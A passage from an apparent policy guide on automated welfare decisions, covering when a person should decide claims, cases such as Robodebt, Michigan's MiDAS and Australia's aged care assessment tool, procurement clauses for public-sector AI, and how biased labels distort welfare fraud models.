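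This argument is strong for fixed rules applied to reliable facts. It is weaker for learned models, which can reproduce the prejudices in past decisions, and it depends on the database containing what matters about a claim.

### The case for a person

Serbia's welfare registry counted long-scrapped cars as property and a donation towards a funeral as income. According to Frota, it excluded between 22,000 and 27,000 people, disproportionately Roma and people with disabilities. Social workers could have seen that a family was poor, but the scheme restricted their freedom to visit homes and check, and gave them little opportunity to act on what they saw. In Peru, officials also turn poverty into data, which software then uses to classify households. Cordella and Gualdi, whose study is the subject of LSE's *How algorithms shape who the state sees*, argue that such systems can change how governments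 decide who deserves support.

Hardship is another reason to leave a decision to a person. A flood, a violent partner or a late diagnosis may matter a great deal to a claim but have no field on the form. Legislators often write discretion into the law for this reason. Australian social security law, for example, lets officials waive a debt in "special circumstances", a phrase Parliament left open because it could not list them all. Software can flag such a case for an official, but if it also decides the case by formula, the agency has fettered that discretion.

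Frota argues that predictive techniques may inform a decision on entitlement but must not constitute it, because predictions are wrong some of the time by design. A legal formula, by contrast, gives the right answer whenever the facts are right. This distinction is useful, but it doesn't help decide what to do when a formula is exact and the result is still cruel.

### Grant or queue, but never refuse

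One compromise is to let the system grant a claim or queue it for a person to decide, but not refuse it. Nowak applies a version of this to humanitarian aid, where software may build a queue for review but "may not reject anyone on its own." Nowak has tested the software only on an invented population, so the work shows that such a system can be built, but not yet that it treats people better.

The reasoning is that an agency can absorb a mistake more easily than a claimant can. If an agency wrongly pays someone £300, it will hardly notice the loss and may recover some of it. If it wrongly refuses £300 to someone with an empty fridge, paying six weeks later doesn't undo the hardship of the wait. People who are wrongly paid also rarely complain, while those wrongly refused may lack the health, English or confidence to appeal. DWP comes close to the rule in how it handles advances, which only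 staff can refuse.

The rule must cover reducing, stopping and reclaiming a benefit as well as refusing one. Otherwise, an agency could grant every claim automatically and later send automatic demands for repayment. The rule must also define a refusal, because someone who needs the fourth level of care but gets the third is recorded as having received a grant. The rule works better for entitlements than for benefits rationed from a fixed budget, where each automatic grant leaves less for people still waiting.

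Fraudsters will also learn which claims are approved without human review. Random control cases like DWP's help counter this, and they mean caseworkers don't see only suspicious files.

### Robodebt: a wrong rule applied to everyone

Robodebt was the popular name for a debt recovery scheme that Australia's welfare department ran from 2015 to 2019. People on unemployment and student benefits reported their earnings every fortnight, and the law based each payment on that fortnight's income. The tax office had less detailed records, which showed the total that each employer had paid a person over the year.

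Software compared the annual income in a person's tax records with the earnings they had reported. If the tax figure was higher, the department wrote to ask the person for an explanation. If the person did not reply, or could not find their payslips, the software divided the annual income evenly across the fortnights, recalculated every payment on that basis and issued a demand for the difference. Many demands included a 10% penalty.

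Suppose a woman earns $26,000 between July and December, at $2,000 a fortnight. She then loses her job and draws a benefit of $550 a fortnight for the rest of the financial year, truthfully reporting no earnings. The benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100 a fortnight. Software that averages her earnings over the year treats her as having earned $1,000 in each of the 26 fortnights. It calculates that she should have received only $100 a fortnight and must repay $450 for each of 13 fortnights, or $5,850, although she owes nothing because she earned nothing while on the benefit.

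She had to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips from an employer that had closed years before, although the burden of proof should have been on the department. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging did not fit the legislation, but the scheme went ahead. In November 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that one such debt was invalid. When the court approved a class action settlement in 2021, it put the unlawful debts at more than $1.7 billion, claimed from about 433,000 people. A royal commission in 2023 called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

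A caseworker whose job was to check that the software had divided by 26 correctly would have approved the woman's debt, because the arithmetic was right. Before Robodebt, compliance officers commonly asked employers for payslips. A reviewer who could still do that, and who could drop a debt that nobody had proved, would have stopped many of these debts. But she would have been correcting the same mistake thousands of times, and only someone senior could stop the averaging. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, raised the problem with her superiors in 2017, but the averaging went on for two more years.

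### MiDAS: fraud findings without a person

Michigan's unemployment agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, in October 2013. The software looked for discrepancies between claims and employers' records. Like Robodebt, it sometimes created false discrepancies by spreading wages evenly over a period, in this case a quarter, and treating people as working in weeks when they had no job.

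When the figures did not match, the system sent the claimant a questionnaire that asked, in effect, whether they had lied to get benefits. Many questionnaires went to online accounts that people no longer opened because they had stopped claiming. If the claimant did not answer within ten days, the system issued a finding of fraud. The claimant then had to repay the benefits, plus a penalty of four times that amount and interest, so someone who had received $2,000 owed at least $10,000. The agency collected the money by taking tax refunds and part of people's wages.

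The agency stopped issuing fully automated findings in 2015. It later reviewed about 22,000 of them and found that 93% were not fraud. It also reviewed about 31,000 findings in which staff had some part, and reversed about 44%.

Human review could have helped more here than in Robodebt, because fraud requires intent, and neither a mismatch between two databases nor an unopened message is evidence of intent. A caseworker required to record the evidence for each finding would usually have had none. The difference between 93% and 44% is consistent with this, although staff may simply have received the clearer cases. Even so, staff approved thousands of false accusations, presumably because they were working from the same discrepancies and unanswered questionnaires as the automated system. To do much better, they would have had to call the claimants.

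### Australia's aged care tool

Since November 2025, software has set the level of ongoing support that older Australians receive under Support at Home, the national home care programme. An assessor interviews the person and fills in the Integrated Assessment Tool, a digital form that draws on 11 clinical questionnaires. An algorithm then uses the answers to assign a funding level or find the person ineligible. An official called an assessment delegate issues the decision and is nominally the final decision maker.

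Guidance from May 2025 had let assessors accept the result or adjust it, according to HelloCare (2025). The new rules ended that for ongoing home support. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026) released internal papers under freedom of information law, including talking points for calls to assessment organisations just before the change. Under these talking points, if the system produces level 5, the assessor "will accept" level 5. Assessors may still override the result to recommend residential care or certain short-term programmes, such as end-of-life care. A prepared answer confirms that there is no exception for First Nations people, though assessors can use culturally appropriate questionnaires. The override button remained in the software. The department planned to monitor who used it and to raise improper use with the organisations through contract management.

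The department gave two main reasons. The first was that people with similar needs should get similar funding wherever they live and whoever assesses them. It has also pointed out that money for aged care is limited. The second was that the Aged Care Rules 2025 prescribe the criteria for each level and, on the department's reading, leave no room for a different one. This differs from Robodebt, to which critics often compare it, because Robodebt's averaging contradicted the legislation. Here the legislation requires the official to follow the computed result, so an assessor who ignored it out of kindness would be acting without authority.

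The department also insists that the tool is rule-based and not artificial intelligence, which is mostly fair. The algorithm has three layers: what the person can do, how far existing help meets their needs, and "compounding factors" that make a case more complex. But as an official noted in an internal email, the rules set out only the first two. The third consists of regression equations, which use statistics to estimate one quantity from others. Because these equations are not in the rules, a reader of the law could not work out every result. The same official thought independent experts could examine the algorithm, because it was not a black box.

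How well the algorithm was tested is disputed. In 2023 the department ran a three-month trial that produced 22,002 assessments. Taylor Fry, a consultancy that reviewed the data, mainly considered a system that would run alongside funding assessments instead of determining them. It advised running such systems for a period without affecting anyone's funding, and it did not examine whether this one was good enough to replace a human decision maker. Two years later the department cited these assessments in its prepared answer to staff who asked how it knew the algorithm would be right without their clinical judgement, but the trial cannot establish that. Aged Care Guide reports that officials conceded in a Senate hearing that nobody had trialled the algorithm before its introduction.

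An expert commentary in Aged Care Insite argues that each of the 11 questionnaires has its own error rate, that the errors compound, and that no study compares the combined results with the services people turn out to need. Errors in different questionnaires may also cancel out, but it would take such a study to find out. The Inspector-General of Aged Care's *Inquiry into the Support at Home Program* (2026) accepts that the tool was meant to bring consistency but concludes that it also rations care and limits spending. If so, an override would cost money, which may be part of the reason for removing it. In April the Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026) called for human oversight, transparency and accessible review.

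People can ask the department to reconsider within 28 days. By Aged Care Guide's count, reviewers changed or set aside 132 of the 224 decisions they ruled on (59%) and upheld the other 92. Another 317 requests were withdrawn or had no legal standing. People who ask for a review are more likely than others to have a good case, so the error rate across all assessments must be lower, perhaps much lower. In June the government also changed the way staff correct mistakes in an assessment. A correction helps someone whose assessor ticked the wrong box, but not someone whose answers are accurate and whose result is still plainly too low. In the second case, the assessor may be tempted to change the answers until the level looks right, which would spoil the data that the department uses to improve the algorithm.

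On 26 October 2026 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, found that the department had administered the system unreasonably. According to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions*, the Ombudsman criticised the department for not explaining how answers become results and for not following two recommendations of the Robodebt royal commission, on openness and independent auditing. The department replied that it had used more than 200,000 assessments from 2024-25 to adjust the algorithm. It had published information about the method three weeks before the finding, but the Ombudsman was not yet sure that outsiders could reproduce a result from it. The investigation did not test whether the results were clinically correct, so nobody has published a reliable figure for how often they are wrong.

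The Ombudsman wants a law that lets delegates substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or against the person's interests. The department only "noted" this and pointed to a narrower procedure for complex cases. The opposition senator Anne Ruston has introduced a bill to restore the override. According to a campaign petition, *End algorithm-only aged care assessments. Let a qualified human decide*, the Senate has passed the bill and the government is blocking it in the lower house. Assessors still have to accept the result. The government expects a review route for exceptional circumstances to open in January 2027, and an independent review of both algorithms should report in the first half of that year.

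### Disability funding may go the same way

The National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS) pays for support for Australians with permanent and significant disabilities. Planners have traditionally built each person's budget item by item. The government now intends to assess support needs in a structured interview and have software generate the budget from the answers, a method some call "robo-planning", according to Healthed's *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care*. The case for it is again consistency, because two people with the same disability can end up with very different budgets, and families that can afford private reports have an advantage.

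The objections are familiar from aged care. Frota mentions staff and advocates who fear that standard packages will miss needs outside the standard categories. In August, Weisenberger argued in *Human v Algorithm. NDIS wrecking ball misses target* (2026) that removing people from the process would damage lives. A month later, Weisenberger added in *I-CANnot. Is the computer algo replacing the clinician up to the task?* (2026) that the algorithm had not been validated and had no approval from the Therapeutic Goods Administration, which regulates medical devices. Whether funding software needs that approval is a legal question, but the missing validation matters even if it doesn't.

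The NDIS announced in August that Parliament had passed new laws for the scheme. The government still has time to learn from aged care before it depends on the new budgets. It could run the software alongside human planners for some months and find out whose results differ and why.

### A short decision procedure

Once a lawyer has checked the proposed rule against the legislation, an agency can usually decide whether to leave a decision to a person by asking four questions. Robodebt would have failed the legal check. The agency should ask the questions separately for granting, refusing, reducing, stopping and reclaiming payments, because the answers often differ.

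1. How much discretion does the law give? If an official must weigh individual circumstances, a person decides. Software may collect facts or order the queue.
2. How clear is the rule? Give 100 old claims to two experienced caseworkers who cannot see each other's answers. If they often disagree about what the rule means, software should at most recommend.
3. How good are the data? Check a random sample against payslips, tenancy agreements or a phone call. The data must also cover the right period, because an accurate annual figure can't show what someone earned in March. If the data fail, a mismatch is a reason to ask the claimant a question and nothing more.
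4. How reversible is the harm? If a mistake could leave someone without food, housing or care before the agency can correct it, software should not refuse, reduce, stop or reclaim. It may still grant.

An annual pension increase passes all four tests, so an agency can automate it fully. A request for an emergency advance fails the tests for discretion and reversibility. Software might approve the easy requests if the law allows, but a person should make every refusal. If even the queue would be based on bad data, the agency should not use the system.

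In Australian home care, the law leaves the official no discretion, the criteria are fairly clear, and the assessor collects the facts in person. But the harm can be severe, because an 88-year-old who falls while waiting for help may never walk again. Under the fourth question, a person should therefore be able to raise the result, which the current rules do not allow. The agency cannot solve this with training or a better screen, so it has to ask for a change in the law. Until the law changes, the agency should not tell claimants that a person decides their level of care.

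## What the purchasing authority must specify, test and contract for

An agency that leaves a decision to a person needs software that lets that person make it, and agencies often buy this software from a company. Five of the seven US cities studied in *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (Johnson, Silva and colleagues, 2025) could not build their own AI systems. The purchasing authority is the public body that specifies, buys and accepts the system, but a different body may use it. A regional office might buy a system for twenty towns, and the people who write the requirements may never have decided a claim.

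Peter, the caseworker in the earlier example, could not see the bank statement or approve a flagged claim on his own. The purchasing authority either asked for those limits or let the supplier choose them before the software went into use. Peter's agency could cut his caseload next week, but it would need the supplier to add the bank statement to his screen, and the supplier might charge for the work or refuse. If the software never recorded which version of the model scored a claim, nobody can add that information to old claims.

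After signing, the authority has little to bargain with. Johnson and colleagues found that cities often did not renegotiate contracts and that, after a system had caused harm, several employees regretted the terms they had agreed to. One city that was struggling to reach its supplier discovered that its contract allowed it five phone calls for support.

### Turning principles into requirements

"Human oversight" is too vague to test, so an authority needs to specify something it can test, such as whether a caseworker can reverse a refusal in three minutes. *Human-AI Interaction Requirements in Public Sector Procurements* (Abbasi, Mikkonen and colleagues, 2026) describes how to write such requirements. The authority starts with a principle, works out what the principle requires of the way people and the system interact, and writes that into a clause. In the paper's example, a caseworker can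 override every recommendation, and the system logs both the recommendation and the final decision.

A clause can set a minimum requirement for every bidder, a criterion for comparing bids, or a condition the system must meet before the authority accepts it. Abbasi and colleagues sort the requirements into five groups. The questions below follow those groups, and the examples apply the questions to benefits.

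| Group | What the authority must settle | Example for a benefit claim |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | What the system explains, to whom and when | The caseworker sees which payslip produced the income figure before she decides |
| Override | Who can depart from a recommendation or stop the system, and where doubtful cases go | She can grant a claim that the system would refuse |
| Competence and workload | What training staff receive, how clear the warnings are, how much staff must absorb at once | Two warnings that matter appear on the screen instead of fourteen that mostly don't |
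| Logging | Which inputs, outputs, reasons and model versions the system records, and who can read them | An appeal body can see what the caseworker saw in March |
| Control of updates | Who approves a change, and what must stay the same | Two identical claims get the same result on Monday and Tuesday |

Abbasi and colleagues warn that an override function can be unusable because the interface is poor or staff have no time. If the contract requires only the function, the supplier can meet it with an override that staff can't use. Workload also depends on the agency, because the supplier can't hire more caseworkers, so the authority has to put some commitments of its own in writing.

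Abbasi and colleagues built this conceptual scheme from existing literature and left empirical validation for future work, so nobody yet knows whether authorities that use it get better systems. It may still help an authority notice what its tender leaves out.

### What to fix at each stage

Abbasi and colleagues divide a purchase into six stages, from needs assessment to monitoring.

In the needs assessment, the authority decides which decisions stay with a person, how long that person needs to make them, and whether it should buy anything. It should also measure how long claims take now and how often decisions are wrong, so that it can later tell whether the system improved either. OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), the White House budget office's memorandum M-25-22, requires US federal agencies to bring together a team for each purchase.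 Its examples of useful expertise include law, privacy, civil rights and budgeting, but not frontline casework. Yet caseworkers are the people most likely to know about local working patterns, such as how many cleaners have two employers.

The tender, the document that invites suppliers to bid, has to contain the mandatory requirements, because procurement law commonly restricts how far an authority can change them once bids are in. It should also state what evidence of performance the authority will accept, because every bidder will promise "high accuracy" if the tender simply asks for it.

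Suppliers usually demonstrate their software during evaluation, using tidy cases they have picked. The authority should bring its own cases, such as one with a page missing from a payslip or a tenancy in two names, and let caseworkers operate the software themselves. M-25-22 tells agencies to test proposed systems before choosing one, "to the greatest extent practicable".

The contract should attach the supplier's answers so that they become obligations, since a statement in a sales presentation may not be binding. It must also settle who owns the data, who may inspect the system, how updates happen, what penalties the supplier faces if the system fails and how the authority can end the contract.

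The acceptance test comes before the authority takes delivery and pays most of the price. Caseworkers with ordinary training should run it on the computers they use every day. The authority must be free to reject the system, which is hard if a minister has already announced the launch date and the old system is about to shut down.

Monitoring continues for as long as the system is in use. M-25-22 suggests evaluations every three or six months and asks agencies, where practicable, to decide in advance what would make them stop using a system. The authority should repeat the acceptance tests after each significant update, because its original acceptance covered only the version it tested.

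### How cities buy AI in practice

Many purchases skip these stages. Between December 2023 and June 2024, Johnson and colleagues interviewed 19 employees of seven US cities, mostly in information technology and innovation departments, and read the cities' procurement documents where they could get them. They concluded that cities acquire most AI without a formal tender. An employee can buy a cheap tool with a government payment card, sign up for a free one or accept a donated one. A city can also join another government's contract, usually without renegotiating its terms.

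Cities set spending thresholds because they cannot hold a competition for every small purchase. One procurement director explained that price serves as a proxy for risk when sorting purchases. Price is a poor guide to the risk of AI tools. One city ran a generative AI pilot for $5, and in another an employee used a free transcription tool that could have passed residents' information to its supplier. A caseworker who pastes a claimant's medical letter into a free summarising tool has spent nothing, so the purchasing department may never hear of it.

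AI also arrives inside products that cities already use. Some suppliers added AI features under existing contracts and would not let cities opt out.

In formal tenders, suppliers often called basic information proprietary, and some refused to break accuracy down by demographic group. Cities generally had to sign a contract before they could use a system behind the supplier's paywall. When suppliers did provide figures, staff could not always interpret them. One privacy specialist wondered how her department was supposed to know whether a supplier's R-squared, a measure of how closely a model fits data, was good.

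In one city, the official in charge declined to buy an AI system because the supplier said information about its model's performance was proprietary. The city's policy required an AI review and did not accept "proprietary" as an answer. In other cities, reviewers asked similar questions but had no power over the purchases, which went ahead. The power to refuse seems to have mattered at least as much as the questions.

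The researchers found participants through their own contacts and referrals, large cities are over-represented, and the study was not specifically about welfare. Its finding that cities acquire most AI without formal tender comes from interviews, not a count of purchases. But nothing in it suggests that smaller places do better, and employees there were less likely to know where to find help. Three of the cities had set up a separate AI review that can cover tools of any price. A welfare agency could do the same for any tool involved in a claim, including donated ones.

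### When suppliers describe their own products

Many US authorities now ask suppliers to fill in a standard form, the AI FactSheet. The GovAI Coalition, a network of state and local governments, wrote the form's 23 open-ended questions. In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) examined 39 forms that suppliers had completed by October 2025 and interviewed nine people from suppliers and ten from public bodies. Two researchers used a published scale to score the forms from 1 to 3 on several subjects.

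Of the 39 forms, 22 got the lowest score on training data. Twenty-one contained no performance results, although 18 of those mentioned some way of measuring performance. Suppliers did better at describing their product's purpose and limits, and 16 forms got the top score for that.

Some suppliers' answers read like advertisements. One wrote that its product would "revolutionize government operations". Another, asked about performance, reported that staff wrote reports 70 to 90% faster, which is useful to know but doesn't show whether the reports were correct. A third reported "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". An authority that receives such a figure should ask how many cases the supplier tested, where they came from and who decided the correct answers. It should also ask what kinds of errors made up the other 10%, because wrongly refusing a claim is more serious than misspelling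 a street name.

The suppliers were vague for several reasons. The coalition publishes many of the forms, and suppliers used them partly as marketing. They feared that competitors would obtain technical details through public records requests. Many had built their product on another company's model and did not know what data had gone into it.

A supplier might disclose more in a confidential tender with a contract at stake, but these suppliers had chosen to deal with a coalition that promotes responsible AI, so others may disclose less. Kuehnert and colleagues, who partnered with the coalition's leaders, recommend using the form to start a conversation and advise authorities to add audits, pilots and tests of their own. A completed form should never be the main evidence for a system that helps decide whether people eat.

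### The European clauses and the American memorandum

An authority can start from the European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025), which public buyers can attach to an agreement. The clauses are voluntary, and the Commission calls them a working document. According to Inside Privacy's *EU’s Community of Practice Publishes Updated AI Model Contractual Clauses*, a group of public buyers published a first draft in September 2023 and the current version in March 2025. The European Commission's *Updated EU AI model contractual clauses* page also offers a commentary and a lighter version for systems that are not high-risk. All of this material predates the 2026 amendments to the AI Act, so a lawyer should check the references to the Act.

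M-25-22, by contrast, binds US federal agencies for tenders issued since 30 September 2025. It was still on the White House list of memoranda in July 2026 and had no successor. OMB's later memorandum on language models, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), supplements it.

| Subject | European model clauses | M-25-22 |
|---|---|---|
| Data rights | The authority keeps the rights to its data, and the supplier may use them only for the contract unless an annex allows more | Without explicit consent, suppliers may never train public or commercial AI on non-public agency data or the system's outputs |
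| Audit access | The authority may audit once a year or after a substantial change, and may publish the conclusions | The supplier must give the agency the access and time it needs for independent evaluation |
| Performance evidence | The supplier tests against measures and thresholds set beforehand, in the authority's own environment if asked | The agency evaluates with data that the supplier cannot see and that resemble real use |
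| Updates | A substantial change requires a new conformity assessment and new documentation | Agencies may require new versions to meet a standard, or a return to the old version |
| Exit | The supplier returns the authority's data in a common format and hands over the logs | Terms must reduce the cost of switching, for example through portable data and models |

The European text is useful because a small town can copy it. But the annex on accuracy is a one-line instruction to the buyer to describe the required levels, and the annex on oversight measures is optional and equally bare. An authority that attaches the clauses without filling in the annexes has a right to an "appropriate level of accuracy" and will have to argue about what that means.

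The American memorandum, M-25-22, is stronger on testing because it calls for test data hidden from the supplier, which prevent the supplier from adjusting the system to pass known cases. However, the memorandum mostly describes what a contract should achieve without supplying the wording, and it softens several duties with phrases such as "where practicable". It also exempts common commercial products with embedded AI, such as word processors. The European annexes, by contrast, can cover even a fixed-rule system that falls outside the AI Act's definition.

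Under the European clauses, the authority pays for the audit. It also pays the supplier a reasonable fee for its time, unless the audit finds a breach. A small authority should budget for the auditor from the start, or it may never use its right to audit.

Neither document fully covers what happens to old decisions when the authority changes supplier. The European clauses deal with data sets and leave rights in the trained model to the main agreement. If a claimant appeals against a refusal after the supplier has gone, the authority may have the log but be unable to run the claim again. The contract should therefore require a working copy of each version of the system to remain available until the last appeal deadline has passed.

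Newer American contract terms for AI have more force. The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs much of the federal government's purchasing, issued them in late September 2026, and they became mandatory on 19 October. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the government may test a language model and suspend its use at any time. The supplier has seven days to report a change that makes the model materially more biased or less reliable. Many food benefits can go unpaid in that time, so a benefits agency should insist on approving changes in advance. The testing and suspension terms apply to language models, so an agency buying a conventional fraud score would need separate terms.

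The GSA clause also lets the government assess models for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, told Will (2026, *‘Hallelujah’*) that she did not know exactly what the phrase meant. Her objection applies to any contract, because a test protects neither the authority nor the supplier unless both can tell in advance what would fail it.

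### Trade secrets

Suppliers have a legitimate interest in secrecy, because a competitor could copy a method that took years to develop. But the Arkansas home-care case shows the risk of a public body using an algorithm that no one on its staff can explain. The authority can reduce this conflict by giving each party only the information it needs. A claimant needs the facts and reasons behind the decision on her claim. The caseworker needs the same information, plus the system's known weaknesses. Only an auditor or a court is likely to need the model itself, and either can examine it under a duty of confidence.

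An authority can do much of its testing without source code, for example by submitting a thousand invented claims and studying the results. It may be acceptable for a supplier to withhold its code, but the authority should end negotiations if the supplier refuses to allow independent tests.

The European clauses contain an optional duty to help explain individual decisions. Suppliers will resist it because it extends to source code and data sets, and lets the authority share the information with affected people as far as necessary. By contrast, the GSA's June draft exempted trade secrets from documentation duties, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).

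A workable compromise is a public summary with a confidential annex, plus a clause stating that confidentiality never limits the reasons a claimant receives or what an auditor may inspect. The authority has to obtain all of this before it chooses a supplier. If the product depends on another company's model, the bidder should also list what it cannot find out, so that the authority can decide whether it can do without that information.

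### Payment by savings or fraud found

A supplier may offer to work for a share of the money its system saves. This appeals to an authority with no budget, because the system seems to pay for itself.

The model in the earlier example flagged 640 claims, of which 150 contained a problem. If the supplier earns €50 for each flagged claim that ends in refusal, it earns €7,500 when caseworkers refuse only those 150. If they also wrongly refuse 100 correct claims, it earns €12,500, two-fifths of it from mistakes. It could earn still more by lowering the threshold for flagging claims. The contract would reward a supplier that behaved this way, although the calculation doesn't prove that any supplier does.

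The fee may also cover work that staff already did. If caseworkers used to find 90 of the 150 bad claims unaided, the model has added at most 60. M-25-22 does not prohibit performance payments, but it tells agencies to consider whether the measures reflect the programme's aims and whether they capture performance at the outset.

A fixed fee, with deductions when the system is unavailable or fails a repeated test, is safer than a bonus. An authority that still wants to pay a bonus should wait until appeal periods have ended, subtract every reversed decision and give equal credit for finding people it has underpaid. It should not pay by the number of claims closed per hour, because the supplier could raise that number by making it tedious for caseworkers to disagree with the system.

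### An invented tender for food vouchers

Norhaven is an invented European city that gives food vouchers to low-income households. Its eight caseworkers handle 24,000 applications a year, each of which takes one caseworker an average of 30 minutes. The city wants software that reads payslips, works out income and grants clear cases, but only a caseworker may refuse an application.

Norhaven expects the software to grant 60% of applications at once, which leaves 9,600 a year for staff. These are the harder applications and take 45 minutes each, while the ones the software grants used to take 20. Staff will therefore need 7,200 hours a year, or almost five caseworkers at 1,500 working hours each. The finance office estimates about three because it assumes that 40% of the applications need 40% of the staff. With three caseworkers, each application would get about 28 minutes. The city discovers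 the error during the needs assessment and budgets for five.

The city's tender contains one clause for each of the five groups of requirements. The city chooses the caseworkers for the tests, and they receive only the supplier's standard training.

1. **Explanation.** For every recommendation, the screen shows the income figure, the document it came from and the rule applied. *Test:* three caseworkers recalculate 30 vouchers using only the screen. The system passes if they can open every document and, once they have corrected any slips of their own, all 30 amounts match.
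2. **Override.** A caseworker can reverse a recommended refusal within three minutes, without a supervisor's approval. *Test:* five caseworkers each reverse four refusals they have already read. The system passes if it issues all 20 vouchers and no reversal takes longer than three minutes.
3. **Workload.** The system gives no caseworker more than nine claims a day and never decides a claim because time has run out. *Test:* the city loads 60 claims for five caseworkers, who leave them untouched overnight. The system passes if it assigns 45, keeps 15 on a visible waiting list and refuses none.
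4. **Logging.** The system records the recommendation, the final decision, the reasons, the caseworker, the time and the software version. *Test:* the city picks 20 completed test claims. The system passes if an auditor who was not present can reconstruct all 20 from an exported file, without the supplier's help.
5. **Updates.** The supplier changes no rule, model or threshold without the city's written approval, and can restore the previous version within four hours. *Test:* the supplier tries to install one unapproved update and one approved update in a test copy, then removes the approved one. The system passes if it blocks the unapproved update, returns to the old version in time and gives the same results as before on 200 stored claims.

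The three-minute limit in the override clause covers only the steps in the software, not the time a caseworker needs to think. Timing starts after she has read the file, so the supplier cannot blame slow reading if the limit is exceeded, and the city has no basis for using the limit to hurry her.

The pass marks are strict because these tests check whether functions work. If one reversal in 20 fails, some claimants will have a caseworker who agrees with them but cannot change the decision. The contract needs a separate standard for the document reader's accuracy, with a tolerated error rate, because the reader will always misread some payslips.

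Norhaven withholds 40% of the price until the system passes every test. If the system fails, the supplier may correct it and try once more. If it fails again, the city can end the contract without paying the rest. The city keeps its old process running in the meantime so that ending the contract remains practical.

Passing the test shows only that the software permits these things. Australian aged care assessors still had an override button after they lost permission to use it for ongoing home support. Norhaven's managers could discourage reversals without breaching the contract, so the city also states the caseworkers' authority in its own written instructions.

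### What expertise the buyer needs

The authority's purchasing team needs someone who knows the benefit rules, someone who decides claims for a living, a procurement lawyer, a specialist in data protection and security, and someone who can design a test and tell when a supplier's figures mean little. One person may fill two of these roles. At least one member of the team needs the power to stop the purchase, or the authority may end up like the cities where reviewers found problems but the contract went ahead anyway.

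Few small authorities employ all these people, but they can get much of the work from others. The GovAI Coalition publishes a vendor agreement alongside its FactSheet, with terms on monitoring, audits and the supplier's duties after an incident. Most of the cities that Johnson and colleagues studied planned to pick the parts they considered important. Some also worked with university researchers or paid consultants. Neighbouring towns can share a lawyer and a set of test claims, and they may learn more by phoning an existing customer than by reading the supplier's brochure. A town that joins another government's contract should at least ask to add its own annex and run its own acceptance tests.

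Norhaven's tests need caseworkers, a stopwatch and some invented claims. A fraud model is harder to test, because the buyer must judge error rates across many real cases. A town with 2,000 claims a year, 2% of them fraudulent, has only about 40 fraudulent claims to test with, even if it finds them all. It should buy such a model only with a larger partner that can evaluate it, and otherwise choose a calculator whose results its own staff can reproduce.

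## Testing a fraud model before it is used on claims

Norhaven's caseworkers could test a voucher calculator with invented claims because the benefit rules determine the right answer. No rule can determine who is cheating, so an agency has to test a fraud model on real claims that somebody has investigated. Most agencies have investigated mainly the claims that already looked suspicious, and this causes much of the trouble with fraud models.

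### From old investigations to a score

Developers begin with past investigations and label each claim according to the investigator's conclusion, such as "fraud" or "no fraud". Amsterdam used about 3,400 investigations to build a model called Smart Check, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). Developers then choose features, the information about each claim that the model may use. Smart Check had 15, including an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of addresses on file. Braun, Constantaras and colleagues, in *Suspicion Machines Methodology*, count 315 features in a model Rotterdam used. Some were caseworkers' impressions, including comments on people's appearance.

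Training then produces the model, which in Rotterdam's case consists of 500 decision trees, each a chain of up to nine questions, such as whether the person is a woman. Each tree corrects some of the mistakes of the trees before it, and the model combines their results into a risk score between 0 and 1.

Finally, someone sets the threshold for flagging a case. Amsterdam sent every application that scored above 0.56 for further checks, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. Rotterdam ranked everyone on benefits and treated the top 10% as high risk. The number of flags can rise and fall with a fixed score, but a city that always takes the top 10% will flag the same share of people even if fraud halves.

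### Old suspicion in the labels

Suppose the north and south of a city have the same number of claimants, and 2% of claims in each half are wrong. Officials have found 20 wrong claims among 1,000 checked in the north and two among 100 checked in the south. If the developers count every unchecked claim as correct, the model will learn that fraud is ten times as common in the north. It will send officials back there, and their findings will go into the next round of training.

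Leaving out the unchecked claims removes that error but not all of the bias. Rotterdam trained its model only on people it had investigated. It had picked some at random, some after anonymous tips, and some in "theme" investigations of, for example, all the young men on benefits in one neighbourhood. Braun and colleagues point out that if tips uncover fraud more often than theme investigations do, and tips lead officials to more women than men, the model will associate being a woman with fraud solely because of how the city chose whom to check.

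Selection can also leave a group almost absent from the training data. People under 27 made up about 7% of Rotterdam's claimants, so a representative training set would have contained about 880 of them, but the actual set contained 52. Age nevertheless influenced the score more than any other feature, and younger people scored higher.

The investigator may also have been wrong. Amsterdam's label was "investigation-worthy", and the city admitted that staff interpreted it subjectively. A model trained on such labels predicts what staff would have concluded.

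Mixing fraud with error makes the labels even worse. Rotterdam told Braun and colleagues that claimants must report changes in their finances or living situation, and that it wanted to spot changes quickly so that nobody received too much or too little for long. That aim is reasonable, but the training label recorded only fraud or no fraud. A cleaner who forgot to report an extra shift could get the same label as a man who invented a tenancy. The model would then learn to identify people whose income and household change often, and caseworkers would see them as likely fraudsters.

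An agency should therefore record separately whether it proved intent, whether the claimant or the agency made a mistake, and whether the claimant was owed money. If it has too few proven fraud cases to train on, its model predicts errors rather than fraud, and a flag should lead to a question about a payslip, not a fraud interview. The choice of label also changes the base rate. Random checks in Rotterdam found some irregularity in about 21% of cases, while a council that advises Amsterdam on behalf of claimants put the share of fraudulent applications at around 3%. The Rotterdam figure covers existing claimants and the Amsterdam figure covers new applicants, but Rotterdam's wider definition probably explains much of the gap.

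### What happens to 100,000 claims

Suppose an agency has 100,000 claims, of which 2,000 (2%) are seriously wrong. Its model catches 70% of these, or 1,400, and misses 600. It also flags 10% of the 98,000 correct claims, or 9,800. Staff receive 11,200 flags, of which 1,400 are right, a precision of 12.5%. Seven of every eight flagged claimants submitted correct claims.

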